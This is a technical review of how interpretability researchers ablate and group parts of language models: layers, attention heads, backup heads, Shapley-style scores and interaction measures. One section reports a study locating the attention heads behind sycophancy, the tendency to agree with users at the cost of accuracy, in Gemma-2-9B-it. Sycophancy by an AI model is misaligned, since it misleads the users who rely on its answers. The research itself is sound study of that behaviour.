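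Sivill and Flach tested Shapley Sets on three artificial functions of seven inputs. It found every group correctly and had an average error of 0, compared with 0.335 to 1.143 for Shapley values. But they defined the correct score for each input as the value of its whole group, so Shapley values could hardly have matched it. On three standard datasets, they removed the input or group with the highest score and measured how close the prediction came to a neutral baseline. For Boston house prices, the remaining distance was 0.007 and 0.020 for the two versions of Shapley Sets and 0.046 for Kernel SHAP, a common approximation of Shapley values. They acknowledge that this comparison may be unreliable, since removing a group can remove several inputs at once.

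The method assumes the model is at least partly additive. If interactions link all the inputs, directly or through other inputs, the method puts them all in one group. That outcome seems likely for attention heads unless the threshold is high enough to ignore weak interactions. The interactions Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small differed more than a hundredfold in size, so the threshold would largely determine the groups. Sivill and Flach also found that one version of their method was very sensitive to the threshold.

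*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies neural additive models, which add up the outputs of several small networks. Each network has its own short list of inputs, so the interactions are known in advance, unlike in a transformer. The method merges inputs connected by a chain of overlapping lists. It can then find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the model's prediction, in a number of main steps proportional to the number of inputs.

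*Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) allows some interaction between groups to keep the groups smaller. It chooses the grouping that minimises the squared difference between the model's output and the sum of the groups' separate effects, plus a penalty for every pair of inputs in the same group. Without the penalty, one group containing everything would always fit perfectly. In the four-component model, {a, b, d} and {c} also fit perfectly, since 8 + 1 = 9. The method chooses this grouping if the penalty is below 4.5 per pair, even though c interacts with both a and b. A good fit to the total is therefore not evidence that the groups are independent.

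### Groups based on the data

Miroshnikov and colleagues group inputs that carry information about each other, whether or not the model combines them. They are concerned that closely related inputs share credit, so each can look unimportant even if together they provide a lot of information. Grouping also reduces computation. For 100 inputs in ten groups of ten, the work to compute an Owen-type score is on the order of 2^20, about a million, instead of 2^100.

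The groups also help with a long-standing disagreement about how to remove an input. One method replaces it with values drawn without regard to the other inputs, while another uses only values that are plausible given the remaining inputs. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same coarse game if the groups are statistically independent. To prove the same for sums of members' Shapley values, they also assume that the model is additive across groups.

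Independence in the data doesn't guarantee this second condition. In x₁ + 2x₂x₃, all three inputs can be statistically independent. A method that groups inputs by dependence would then put x₂ and x₃ in different groups, even though the model multiplies them. Conversely, the effects of two closely correlated inputs may just add up. The same applies to model components. For example, two attention heads can be active on the same texts without affecting each other's contribution.

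Groups can also be based on knowledge of the subject, and *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) describes a way to check them. The method is to train a model that allows any interaction within a group but none between groups, then compare its predictions with those of an unrestricted model. In one dataset, 124 features were divided into 13 categories of related features. In the two datasets with groups based on meaning, the restricted model was almost as accurate as the unrestricted one, and it lost much less accuracy than a model in which every feature had to act alone. This is good evidence that the task can be done without interactions between the groups. The unrestricted model may still use them, because two models can make equally good predictions in different ways.

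## Whole layers and windows of layers as units

Researchers who ablate parts of a language model rarely search for the best groups first. Most use whole layers because the architecture already separates them, there are few of them (12 in GPT-2 small, 32 in many models with seven or eight billion parameters), skipping one is easy, and permanently deleting one makes the model smaller and faster. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers because there was no settled way to group neurons into meaningful units, but they acknowledged that layers were probably too coarse to capture everything relevant.

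"Layer" can mean three different units here. Some experiments remove only a layer's attention block, some only its MLP, and some both.

### What changes downstream

Ablating a layer changes the residual stream that all later layers read. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures how much the output of each later layer changes when a single layer is skipped. Skipping an early layer changes later computation considerably, while skipping one in the second half of the model changes it little.

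A change to one layer can affect a later layer directly or through the layers in between. An experimenter can isolate the direct effect by subtracting the earlier layer's contribution from the input of one later layer, without intervening elsewhere in the run. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this test to text that a model is generating. It also compares ablating a layer throughout with ablating it only while the model processes the prompt.

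The measured effect of ablating a layer therefore combines the loss of its own contribution with the response of everything after it.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues separated these two parts in a 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They first measured each layer's direct effect on the predicted token's logit, without ablating anything, by converting the layer's output into logits with the model's own final step. They then ablated the layer and recorded how far that logit fell, which is the total effect.

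They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation also deprives later layers of information. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. To find out why, they measured the direct effects of the later layers again during the ablated run. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the predicted token, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. This is the Hydra effect, which resembles the backup heads in GPT-2 small but occurs between whole layers. Earlier researchers had suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model's developers had not used it.

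The MLP layers responded too. In the intact model, many late MLPs lower the logit that the attention layers raise, but they lower it less once an attention layer is ablated. For ablations in the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The MLPs' share of the response varied with depth, and after ablations of attention layer 23 they accounted for nearly all of it.

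A hypothetical example with the same 70 percent shows how this affects measurements. Attention layer A feeds a later attention layer, B, and a later MLP, M. B and M do not affect each other.

| Contribution to the logit | Intact model | A ablated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| M | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 1.1 |

Ablating A lowers the logit by only 0.9, although A contributes 3. The interaction between A and B is +1.1, because ablating B lowers the logit by 1.1 more when A is already ablated. The interaction between A and M is +1, because ablating M raises the logit by 1.5 in the intact model but by only 0.5 without A. Both interactions are superadditive, so the sign of an interaction cannot distinguish a backup layer from an opposing layer that weakens when A is ablated. Merging all three layers would give a unit with an effect of 2, while the separate effects of 0.9,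 0.5 and −1.5 add up to −0.1.

McGrath and colleagues did not ablate layers in combination, so they did not measure such interactions. They also did not look inside the layers, so they could not tell whether the same heads take over on different prompts.

### A four-layer window in Laya

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) compares windows of neighbouring layers with single layers in Laya, a 28-layer model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a short name and a one-sentence description, and the model computes the option's score at a marker token placed in front of it. The researchers moved every name onto another option's description and counted how often the model chose the option with the right name over the one with the right description. Their own fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the right name on 66.9 percent of 320 questions.

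They then blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name in all 16 heads of the chosen layers. They left the rest of each layer in place, so the unit is one kind of connection within a layer.

| Layers with name connections blocked | Model follows the name |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 16 only | 25.6% |
| 12 to 15 | 56.6% |
| 14 to 17 | 16.2% |
| 16 to 19 | 15.0% |
| 18 to 21 | 51.6% |
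| All 28 | 3.8% |

No single layer matched the best windows. Blocking layers 14 to 17 also barely changed accuracy when the names were in their original places (90.0 percent, compared with 90.3 percent without blocking).

Blocking layers 14 to 17 together lowers the rate by about 51 points. Blocking layer 16 alone lowers it by 41, and layer 17 alone by at least 5. Khan and colleagues conclude that the model reads the name redundantly across several layers, but blocking the window would also have a larger effect than blocking any single layer if the layers contributed independently. If they backed each other up, the window's effect would be larger than the sum of the single-layer effects. The measurements leave less than 5 points for layers 14 and 15 and all the interactions combined, unless blocking layer 14 or 15 alone raises the rate.

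Another of their experiments points to layer 16. They copied the markers' internal state from a run with the original names into a run with the swapped names. On the two held-out sets of answer options, copying the state after layer 15 restored 14 percent of the right description's lost advantage, and copying it after layer 16 restored 70 percent.

The windows overlap, so they are not a grouping, and their effects cannot be treated as those of separate units in one coarse game. They work better as a way to search for important layers. As the window slides, the effect is large when the window includes both layers 16 and 17 and much smaller when it includes neither.

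### Opposing heads in one layer

The same four layers also move information from the descriptions to the markers. Blocking attention from the markers to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised the share of questions on which the model followed the name from 66.9 to 86.2 percent. Removing all the attention in one of these layers therefore removes two opposing influences.

Khan and colleagues also ablated each of the model's 448 heads separately, replacing its output with an average. They measured how much this reduced the score of the option with the right name relative to the option with the right description. For each layer, they added up the positive effects (from heads that raise this relative score) and, separately, the negative effects (from heads that lower it). Finally, they ablated all 16 heads of a layer together. The table lists every layer that stands out in at least one of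 these experiments.

| Layers | Blocking name connections lowers name-following by 5 points or more | Positive total among the five largest | Negative total among the three largest | Ablating all 16 heads lowers name-following by 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 11, 12, 15 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2, 10 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 16 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 17 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
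| 13, 20 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 8 | No | No | Yes | No |

Cancellation is visible in layer 16. Of the five layers with the largest positive totals, it is the only one that also has a large negative total. It is also the only one of the five where ablating the whole layer's attention does not lower the name-following rate by at least 5 points. Yet blocking only the layer's name connections lowers the rate by 41 points on the same 320 questions, and ablating just one of its heads, 16.3, lowers it by 8.8 points.

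The evidence is strong but not conclusive. The 8.8 points come from a different sample of 80 questions, where they amount to seven answers. The totals for each layer are in logits, while the whole-layer results are percentages of answers. Adding up single-head effects leaves out the 65,519 possible interactions among two or more of the 16 heads, some of which could offset the positive effects. Ablating a layer's heads changes its output at every token, whereas blocking name connections changes only the information the markers receive. Measuring the whole layer's effect in logits on the 80 questions used for the single heads would show how much of the cancellation comes from opposing heads and how much from interactions.

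Khan and colleagues write that ablating whole layers leads to the same region as their other experiments. But the six layers that stand out when all heads are ablated include none of the four that stand out when name connections are blocked. A researcher who first screened whole layers and kept only those with a clear effect would have discarded layer 16.

Another version of Laya shows how an opposing influence can hide a mechanism. The researchers had trained it on examples with changed names, so it learned to rely on descriptions and followed the name on only 11.2 percent of questions. Blocking the description connections in layers 14 to 17 raised this to 55.9 percent, which shows that the model still read the names but the descriptions had outweighed them. Blocking the name connections in the same layers reduced it from 11.2 to 4.7 percent, which alone would suggest that there was little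 name reading to remove.

### Interactions between components in different layers

In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) measured interactions between attention heads and MLPs in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 28-layer model. The task was again to work out which of two people receives something. For each of five pairs of names, a search selected six important components, which could be single heads or whole MLPs. In the three selections that contained both kinds, Khemais zeroed the first head and the first MLP that the search had found, separately and then together.

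| Names in the text | Order of the two components | Size of the interaction relative to the separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | MLP first | 0.124 |
| Alice and Bob | MLP first | 0.327 |
| Sarah and Tom | Head first | 0.066 |

The last column divides the size of the interaction by the sum of the sizes of the two separate effects. For Alice and Bob, adding the separate effects would therefore give a seriously wrong estimate of the joint effect. For Sarah and Tom, both separate effects were positive but the interaction was −0.117 logits. Khemais looked for a rule for predicting the interaction's sign from the separate effects and found none. Three pairs are too few to say how large such interactions usually are, and each MLP is a group of thousands of neurons whose interactions with the head could partly cancel.

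Khemais also tested combinations of components from several layers in five very small transformers, with 1,440 measurements in all. Each measurement was the difference between the true joint effect and the sum of the components' contributions in the intact model. The first part of this difference is the error already present when the components in each layer are ablated without those in the others, and the second comes from interactions between layers. The median sizes were 0.31 logits for the first part and 0.59 for the second, but only 0.30 for the total, so the two parts often partly cancelled. For one pair of heads in neighbouring layers, the first part had a median size of 3.85 logits and the total only 0.11.

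In the example with A, B and M, ablating A alone gives an effect 2.1 smaller than A's contribution, because B and M respond. Ablating all three prevents B and M from responding, so the joint effect is exactly the sum of the three contributions, 3 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 2. The interactions of +1.1 and +1 make up for the missing 2.1. A group's joint effect can therefore look perfectly additive even though its members respond strongly to one another.

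### Layers as Shapley players

Engineers who compress models also need to know how layers interact, because they want to remove or simplify several at once. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the two layers that are least important individually are not the best pair to delete. It measures performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

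| Deleted layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 27 | 14.98 |
| 10 | 14.99 |
| 11 | 15.02 |
| 27 and 10 | 15.45 |
| 10 and 11 | 15.43 |

Deleting layer 27 first and then testing the remaining layers again also leads to the worse pair. But the difference is only 0.03, and another sample of text might reverse it.

A model with 32 layers has about 4.3 billion possible subsets. Ding and colleagues test a sample of them, spread evenly over several subset sizes, and train a small neural network to predict how well the model performs with any subset. They use these predictions to estimate each layer's Shapley value, then delete the layers with the lowest values.

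The results are good but uneven. Removing 12 layers from LLaMA-2-7B gave a perplexity of 38.1 on WikiText2, compared with 58.1 for SLEB, a method that removes layers step by step. With three layers removed, SLEB was slightly better, at 14.2 against 14.7. With 12 layers removed from LLaMA-3-8B, SLEB was much better on WikiText2 but worse on two other datasets.

Shapley values do not really solve the problem in the table of pairs, because one score per layer cannot show that layers 10 and 11 in particular are a good pair to delete. Using the small network to compare whole sets of layers directly would fit the original problem better.

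Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *All for 1-Bit*, use layers as the upper level of a hierarchy. They compress a model's weights to about one bit each and have to decide which parts get more of the limited storage. They first use Shapley estimates to divide the storage among layers, then use a second set of estimates to divide each layer's share among its parts. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, the first step reduced perplexity from 30.5 to 25.5, and the second reduced it to 24.2.

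The second step measures damage to the layer's own output instead of the model's predictions, so it does not divide up the score from the first step as an Owen value would. It also never gives a part a negative score. If degrading one part cancels error from another, the method keeps the earlier, higher error and counts the contribution as zero. This is sensible for distributing storage, but in a study of how a model works it would hide opposition like that found in layer 16 of Laya.

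### States the model never reaches

One objection to all these experiments is that removing large units puts a model into states that never occur in normal use, so the measurements may describe a broken model instead of the intact one. In the comparison by Ding and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B pruned with one standard method had a perplexity of 79 on WikiText2 after six layers were removed and 5,928 after nine. An ordinary Shapley value gives equal total weight to subsets of every size, so much of a layer's score can come from models this badly damaged.

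Zhao, Derakhshan and colleagues (2025), in *IMPQ*, argue that such abrupt damage makes Shapley estimates for layers unreliable. Instead of removing each layer, they reduce the precision of its weights from four bits to two, so that performance declines more gradually. They also estimate interactions between layers from how the layers' contributions vary together across random orders, then halve these estimates to limit noise. But the results describe how sensitive a layer is to reduced precision, which an essential layer could still tolerate well.

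Replacing a layer's output is gentler than deleting the layer. McGrath and colleagues replaced it with outputs that the same layer had really produced on 15 other prompts, a method called resampling. The effects varied so much between prompts that they had to average them. The rest of the residual stream still comes from the original prompt, so later layers receive a mixture that may never occur naturally. Resampling has one advantage for groups, which is that the members stay consistent with one another if all the replacements come from the same prompt. In the extreme case, replacing every component's output gives a normal run on the other prompt.

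An average output has a typical size but may not match anything the layer ever produces. Khan and colleagues, who used averages, acknowledge this objection and repeated one experiment with zeros. Without ablation, the model followed the name on 75.0 percent of test questions. Ablating the ten heads that most favoured the name lowered this to 66.9 percent with averages and 65.0 percent with zeros. The similar results suggest that the choice matters little for these ten heads, but the check did not cover whole layers, where the objection is more serious.

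Performance on an ordinary task roughly indicates how much else an ablation has broken. Blocking Laya's name connections in four layers hardly affected its accuracy with the original names. Ablating the 80 heads that most favoured the name reduced that accuracy from 90.3 to 41.9 percent, while ablating random sets of 80 heads left it at 85.2 percent on average. Those 80 heads clearly do more than read names, so the fall in name-following after their removal is weak evidence about name reading in particular.

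The direct effect avoids the objection, since it requires no ablation. But it includes only what a layer writes straight to the output, not what later layers do with its results. In the Chinchilla model, the early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, so a study of direct effects alone would have missed nearly everything they do.

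## Name-mover heads and their backups in GPT-2 small

McGrath and colleagues could not tell which heads took over when they ablated a layer of their Chinchilla model, but researchers have identified such heads for one task in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification because the missing word names the person who receives something. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

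The task can be solved by finding all the names, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this signal to direct attention away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. Name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 do most of the copying (9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero). In a test of what these three heads write when they attend to a name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

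Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to, which makes the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging limits the model's loss when it makes a mistake. Eight backup name movers normally do little, but they copy the name to the output when researchers ablate the regular name movers.

### Three ways to group eleven heads

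Gong and colleagues ablated the three name movers and the eight backups separately and together. They used 96 prompts from a single template, and the intact model's logit difference on them was 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Measured as one unit, the three name movers have an effect of only 11 percent of the logit difference, almost exactly the sum of their individual effects. They look like three minor heads working independently, and the backups look much the same.

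Ablating a unit that contains all eleven heads removes half of the logit difference, so the unit clearly matters. But we can't tell from this effect alone that the heads are redundant, because eleven independent heads with effects of about 0.12 each would give the same total of 1.30.

Grouping the heads into two units, one for the name movers and one for the backups, shows the redundancy. The interaction between the units is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, which is more than their separate effects combined. Random sets of eleven heads are roughly additive, so the interaction is not just due to ablating many heads at once. However, a researcher has to know which heads are the backups before choosing this grouping.

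### What replaces the name movers

Ablating the name movers has a small overall effect but causes a large change inside the model. Gong and colleagues measured how much each set of heads contributes directly to the logit difference.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| **Logit difference of the model** | **2.57** | **2.29** |

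The backups' response, which the paper uses to explain the small net loss, accounts for only about half of the compensation. The backups' contribution rises by 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads rises by 1.17. Those 133 heads include the two negative name movers, which have less to oppose once the name movers are gone. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their direct contribution grew, negative head 10.7 was repeatedly among the top eight. Opposing MLPs were similarly part of the Hydra effect in Chinchilla.

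To test whether the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and held the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This test is more specific than ablating the backups because it removes only their response and keeps their normal contribution.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation to find backups without knowing them in advance. The researcher has to supply the primary set, here the three name movers. The method treats this set as one unit and scores each of the other 141 heads as follows:

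1. Ablate the head in the intact model and record how the logit of every token in the vocabulary changes.
2. Ablate the whole primary set and record the logits as a new reference.
3. With the primary set still ablated, ablate the head as well and record how the logits change from the new reference.
4. Calculate the size of both changes and subtract the first from the second.

The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability p the intact model gives it, averaged over prompts:

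size(v) = average of Σ p_i · (v_i − v̄)²,

where v_i is the change in token i's logit and v̄ is the weighted mean of these changes. Subtracting the mean removes any shift that is the same for all tokens, since such a shift has no effect on the model's probabilities.

A dormant backup has a small effect at step 1 and a larger one at step 3, so it gets a high score. A head that has the same effect at both steps gets a score near zero, even if that effect is large.

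By the merging identity, the difference between a head's two logit changes is the sum of all its interactions with the primary set. The cost of measuring this sum grows only linearly with the number of candidates:

| What the researcher measures | Ablations with 3 primary heads | With 10 primary heads |
|---|---|---|
| Total interaction with the primary set | 283 | 269 |
| Pair interactions with each primary head | 567 | 1,484 |
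| Every interaction separately | 1,135 | 138,239 |

For the name movers, separating all the terms would therefore have been affordable. The saving becomes essential for larger sets.

### What the total can miss

Grouping heads saves work, but terms of opposite sign can cancel, for example if a head backs up one name mover and works in series with another. Gong and colleagues note that terms of different orders can also cancel. Squaring each prompt's change before averaging at least prevents changes on different prompts from cancelling.

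Comparing sizes can also miss interactions that reverse a head's effect. Suppose a head raises the right name's logit by 1 in the intact model and lowers it by 1 after the name movers are removed. Its interaction with the primary set is large, but its score is zero because both changes have the same size. This could matter in GPT-2 small, where the 118 heads outside the circuit switch as a group from helping to harming when the circuit is missing.

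The method also tests only one candidate at a time, so it misses interactions that need several backups. The paper's measurements give an estimate of how much it misses. Ablating a single backup lowers the logit difference by 0.046 on average in the intact model and by 0.102 when the name movers are also ablated. Over eight backups, the increase adds up to about 0.45. The full interaction between the two units is 0.72, so the remaining 0.27 must come from interactions that involve at least two backups and at least one name mover, which means the backups also compensate for each other.

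### Recovering the known backups

To test the method, Gong and colleagues checked how highly it ranked the eight documented backups. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5.

| Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
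| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect, using pair interactions only | 0.927 |
| Growth in effect, using the total interaction | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two situations. Higher-order interactions add little here, so measuring the pairs separately would have found nearly the same heads with twice the compute.

The top of the ranking, which is the part a researcher would use, matches the documented backups less well than an AUC of 0.941 suggests. Only four of the top eight heads are documented backups, and only six of the top 20. Some of the others may be undocumented backups. With the name movers ablated, holding the method's top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups.

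The benchmark also favours the method, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers and looking for heads that responded. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list of five dormant heads using only measurements on the intact model. The method reached an AUC of 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for single ablation, so its success does not depend on how the first list was made.

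In the best control for the choice of primary set, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads and kept the 16 that most resembled the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change in output. Removing these trios instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of 0.40 on new prompts. The ranking depends on which heads are missing, since similar damage elsewhere does not reproduce it.

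Adding unrelated heads to the set of name movers is less harmful, but it still makes the result less clear. The AUC was 0.92 with one unrelated head added and 0.74 with four. Leaving out name movers did no harm, as the AUC was 0.94 with one removed and 0.97 with two removed, so for this circuit it is safer to make the primary set too small than too large.

A further test shows that the wrong group of heads can come close to the right total damage. Gong and colleagues kept only a circuit's heads active, removed the name movers, and compared the resulting damage with the damage in the full model. For the circuit without backups, the two differed by 0.47. Adding the method's top eight heads reduced the gap to 0.24. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after removal reduced it to 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup.

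Evidence from other models is weaker because no other circuit has a comparable list of known backups. In eight larger or newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the task was to continue a repeated sequence of tokens. In every model, removing the method's top ten heads along with the primary set did more damage than removing ten random heads. But in three of them, removing the next ten heads known to do the same job did even more damage.

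### Dormant backups or counterweights

The word "backup" suggests a head that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the response is already present in the intact model. To test this, they varied the signal from an earlier component gradually. They call the strength of the signal the dose, λ: it is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal favours neither answer, and −1 when it favours the opposite answer. They then fitted a straight line to each later component's contribution:

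contribution = own + γ · λ.

If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If a component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise.

Ahmad and colleagues ran their main experiments on true and false statements in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. Of 81 later components, such as single neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range. They acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit equally well. Of the ten heads they could test in the name-moving circuit of GPT-2 small, seven followed the law, all as counterweights.

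Results from Gong and colleagues support the gradual response. They scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter and measured the average damage from ablating one backup. The damage rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

A head that counts as a "counterweight" because its slope is negative can still help in the intact model, and the eight backups do help as a group. Their direct contribution is +0.57, and ablating them all lowers the logit difference by 0.30. The name is therefore misleading if it suggests that the backups oppose the right answer, and it fits the two negative heads better.

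The straight line matters for grouping because a backup that responds in proportion to the sum of three name movers' outputs has a pair interaction with each of them and no higher-order interactions. This would explain why pair interactions alone recovered the backups almost as well as the total. It cannot be the whole explanation in every model, because in models where two neurons carried the true-or-false signal, a slight disturbance to both changed the later components by more than the sum of the separate changes.

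Ahmad and colleagues also point out that the dose differs depending on whether outputs are replaced with zeros, averages or outputs from other texts, and that it can vary from prompt to prompt. The measured size of an interaction therefore depends on the replacement. The ranking of backups seems less sensitive to this choice, since Gong and colleagues got AUCs between 0.941 and 0.974 with four kinds of replacement.

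### Sycophancy heads and the choice of measure

The name movers were tested on one task, and the same group of heads can behave differently on other texts. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B-it in *Gotta Catch them all*. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when this makes answers less accurate. They instructed the model to play a character who agrees out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They ablated important heads individually and in groups, and measured how much the model's next-token prediction changed.

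| Reason for agreeing | Ten heads: sum of single effects | Ten heads: joint effect | Ten heads: ratio | Six heads: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| Winning approval | 0.035 | 0.052 | 1.48 | 0.17 |
| Avoiding conflict | 0.048 | 0.061 | 1.27 | 0.24 |

The ten-head group is nearly additive for warmth and superadditive for the other two. A six-head group is strongly subadditive for all three. Jain and colleagues conclude that the six heads compensate for one another, but this conclusion repeats the confusion about signs in the jet study.

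These heads may not interact. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions before and after ablation. A derivation by Gong and colleagues shows that, for small changes, this divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose two heads do not interact, so their effects on the logits add up. If both shift the logits in the same direction by the same amount, ablating them together changes the logits twice as much as ablating one, and the divergence is four times as large, which gives a ratio of 2. If they shift the logits by the same amount in opposite directions, the ratio is 0. All the ratios in the table could arise in this way.

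Conditional co-ablation also squares the change in the logits but avoids this problem by comparing the same head in two situations. If effects on the logits are additive, both changes are identical and the score is zero.

The effects of the same ten heads combine differently across the three kinds of sycophancy, whether the cause is interaction or overlap in direction. A researcher who measured the group only on warmth prompts would wrongly expect the heads' individual effects to predict their joint effect on the other two kinds.

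Counting changed answers can also make heads look redundant. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models given an image that conflicts with their prior knowledge. In 85.5 percent of the examples where ablating a group of 21 heads changed Qwen-VL 7B's answer, ablating any one of those heads alone did not. The figure was 35.3 percent in PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounted for 60.3 percent of the group's effect.

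The paper treats these percentages as a measure of redundancy, but independent heads would produce the same pattern. If an answer leads by 3 logits and each of 21 heads contributes 0.3 to that lead, ablating any one head doesn't change the answer, but ablating all 21 does. Single ablations in this study reduced the lead by 0.2 to 1.7, which means many of the heads were already contributing to it. A similar doubt applies to Wang and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small could still identify the indirect object with any one MLP after the first removed, but not with all of them removed.

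### Every subset of five heads

If a group is small, researchers can ablate every subset of it. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) selected groups of five heads in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each group mattered for one kind of question, such as arithmetic or whether a number is odd or prime. Quirke then ablated all 31 non-empty subsets of each group, which took 45 to 90 minutes per group on one A100 GPU. The table gives the fall in the log-probability of the right answer for five of the groups.

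| Group | Largest single effect | Sum of five single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, arithmetic | 0.258 | 0.385 | 0.364 |
| Qwen, digits | 0.154 | 0.286 | 0.242 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 0.042 | 0.184 | 0.166 |
| Llama, digits | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.545 |
| Mistral, digits | 0.175 | 0.718 | 0.543 |

One head, L23H12, accounts for most of the Qwen arithmetic group's effect, and the other four heads contribute little. The Llama digits group's effect is spread across its heads, each of which accounts for less than a third of the joint effect. A researcher who ablated only whole groups could not tell these cases apart.

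Heads in the same group can also act at different times. Quirke ablated heads in the Llama digits group, then restored their original outputs either while the model read the question or while it produced the answer. Restoring head L0H5 during the question repaired all the damage, while restoring L28H19 helped only during the answer. Restoring all five heads during the question repaired 36 percent of the damage, and restoring them during the answer repaired 82 percent, so the group's results don't describe either of these two heads.

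All five joint effects in the table are somewhat smaller than the sums of the individual effects, so none of these groups shows the strong superadditivity of the name movers and their backups. Quirke chose heads by how much damage ablating each one alone caused. Ablating a dormant backup alone causes almost none, so this selection was unlikely to produce a strongly superadditive group. Testing every subset of a group measures only the interactions among its own heads, so it would miss a backup that the selection left out.

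Conditional co-ablation and exhaustive testing would therefore work well in sequence, the first to find the candidates and the second to separate their interactions. A complete table for the three name movers and eight backups requires 2,047 ablations, about a fifth of the number needed to test every pair of heads in GPT-2 small. It would show which combinations make up the interaction of 0.72 and whether any large terms within it cancel each other out.

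## Groups of attention heads found by clustering

Exhaustive testing and conditional co-ablation both start from heads a researcher has already picked. In two studies from 2026, an algorithm instead sorts a model's attention heads into groups, and the researcher then ablates one group to see whether it matters. One study groups heads by their weights, and the other by how they behave on a collection of texts.

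### Links between output and input weights

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures how well the output of one head lines up with the input of a later head. A head's weights determine which directions in the residual stream it writes to and which it reads from. If W is the matrix that describes what the earlier head writes and R the matrix that describes what the later head reads, the coupling coefficient is

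C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖),

where ‖ ‖ stands for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C lies between 0 and 1, and its square is a weighted average:

C² = Σ p_k · q_l · cos²θ_kl, summed over all k and l.

Here p_k is the share of the reader's squared weight on its k-th input direction, q_l is the share of the writer's squared weight on its l-th output direction, and θ_kl is the angle between the two directions. Suppose the stream had only two dimensions, and the first held 90 percent of the writer's squared weight and 80 percent of the reader's. Then C² = 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.74. With random orientations, C² would average 1 divided by the number of dimensions, or 0.5 in this example and 1/768 in GPT-2 small.

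A head uses its input to form queries (what it tries to match), keys (what the queries are matched against) and values (what it copies), so each pair of heads has three coefficients. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, which makes 28,512 coefficients.

Nearly half of these coefficients are well above chance, so beating chance is too low a threshold for a useful network. Wang instead compares each coefficient with others of the same type between heads the same number of layers apart. By this test, 1,051 coefficients stand out, and at most 5 percent of them are expected to be false positives. Two heads are linked if any of their coefficients stand out, and the link has a strength of 1, 2 or 3 depending on how many do.

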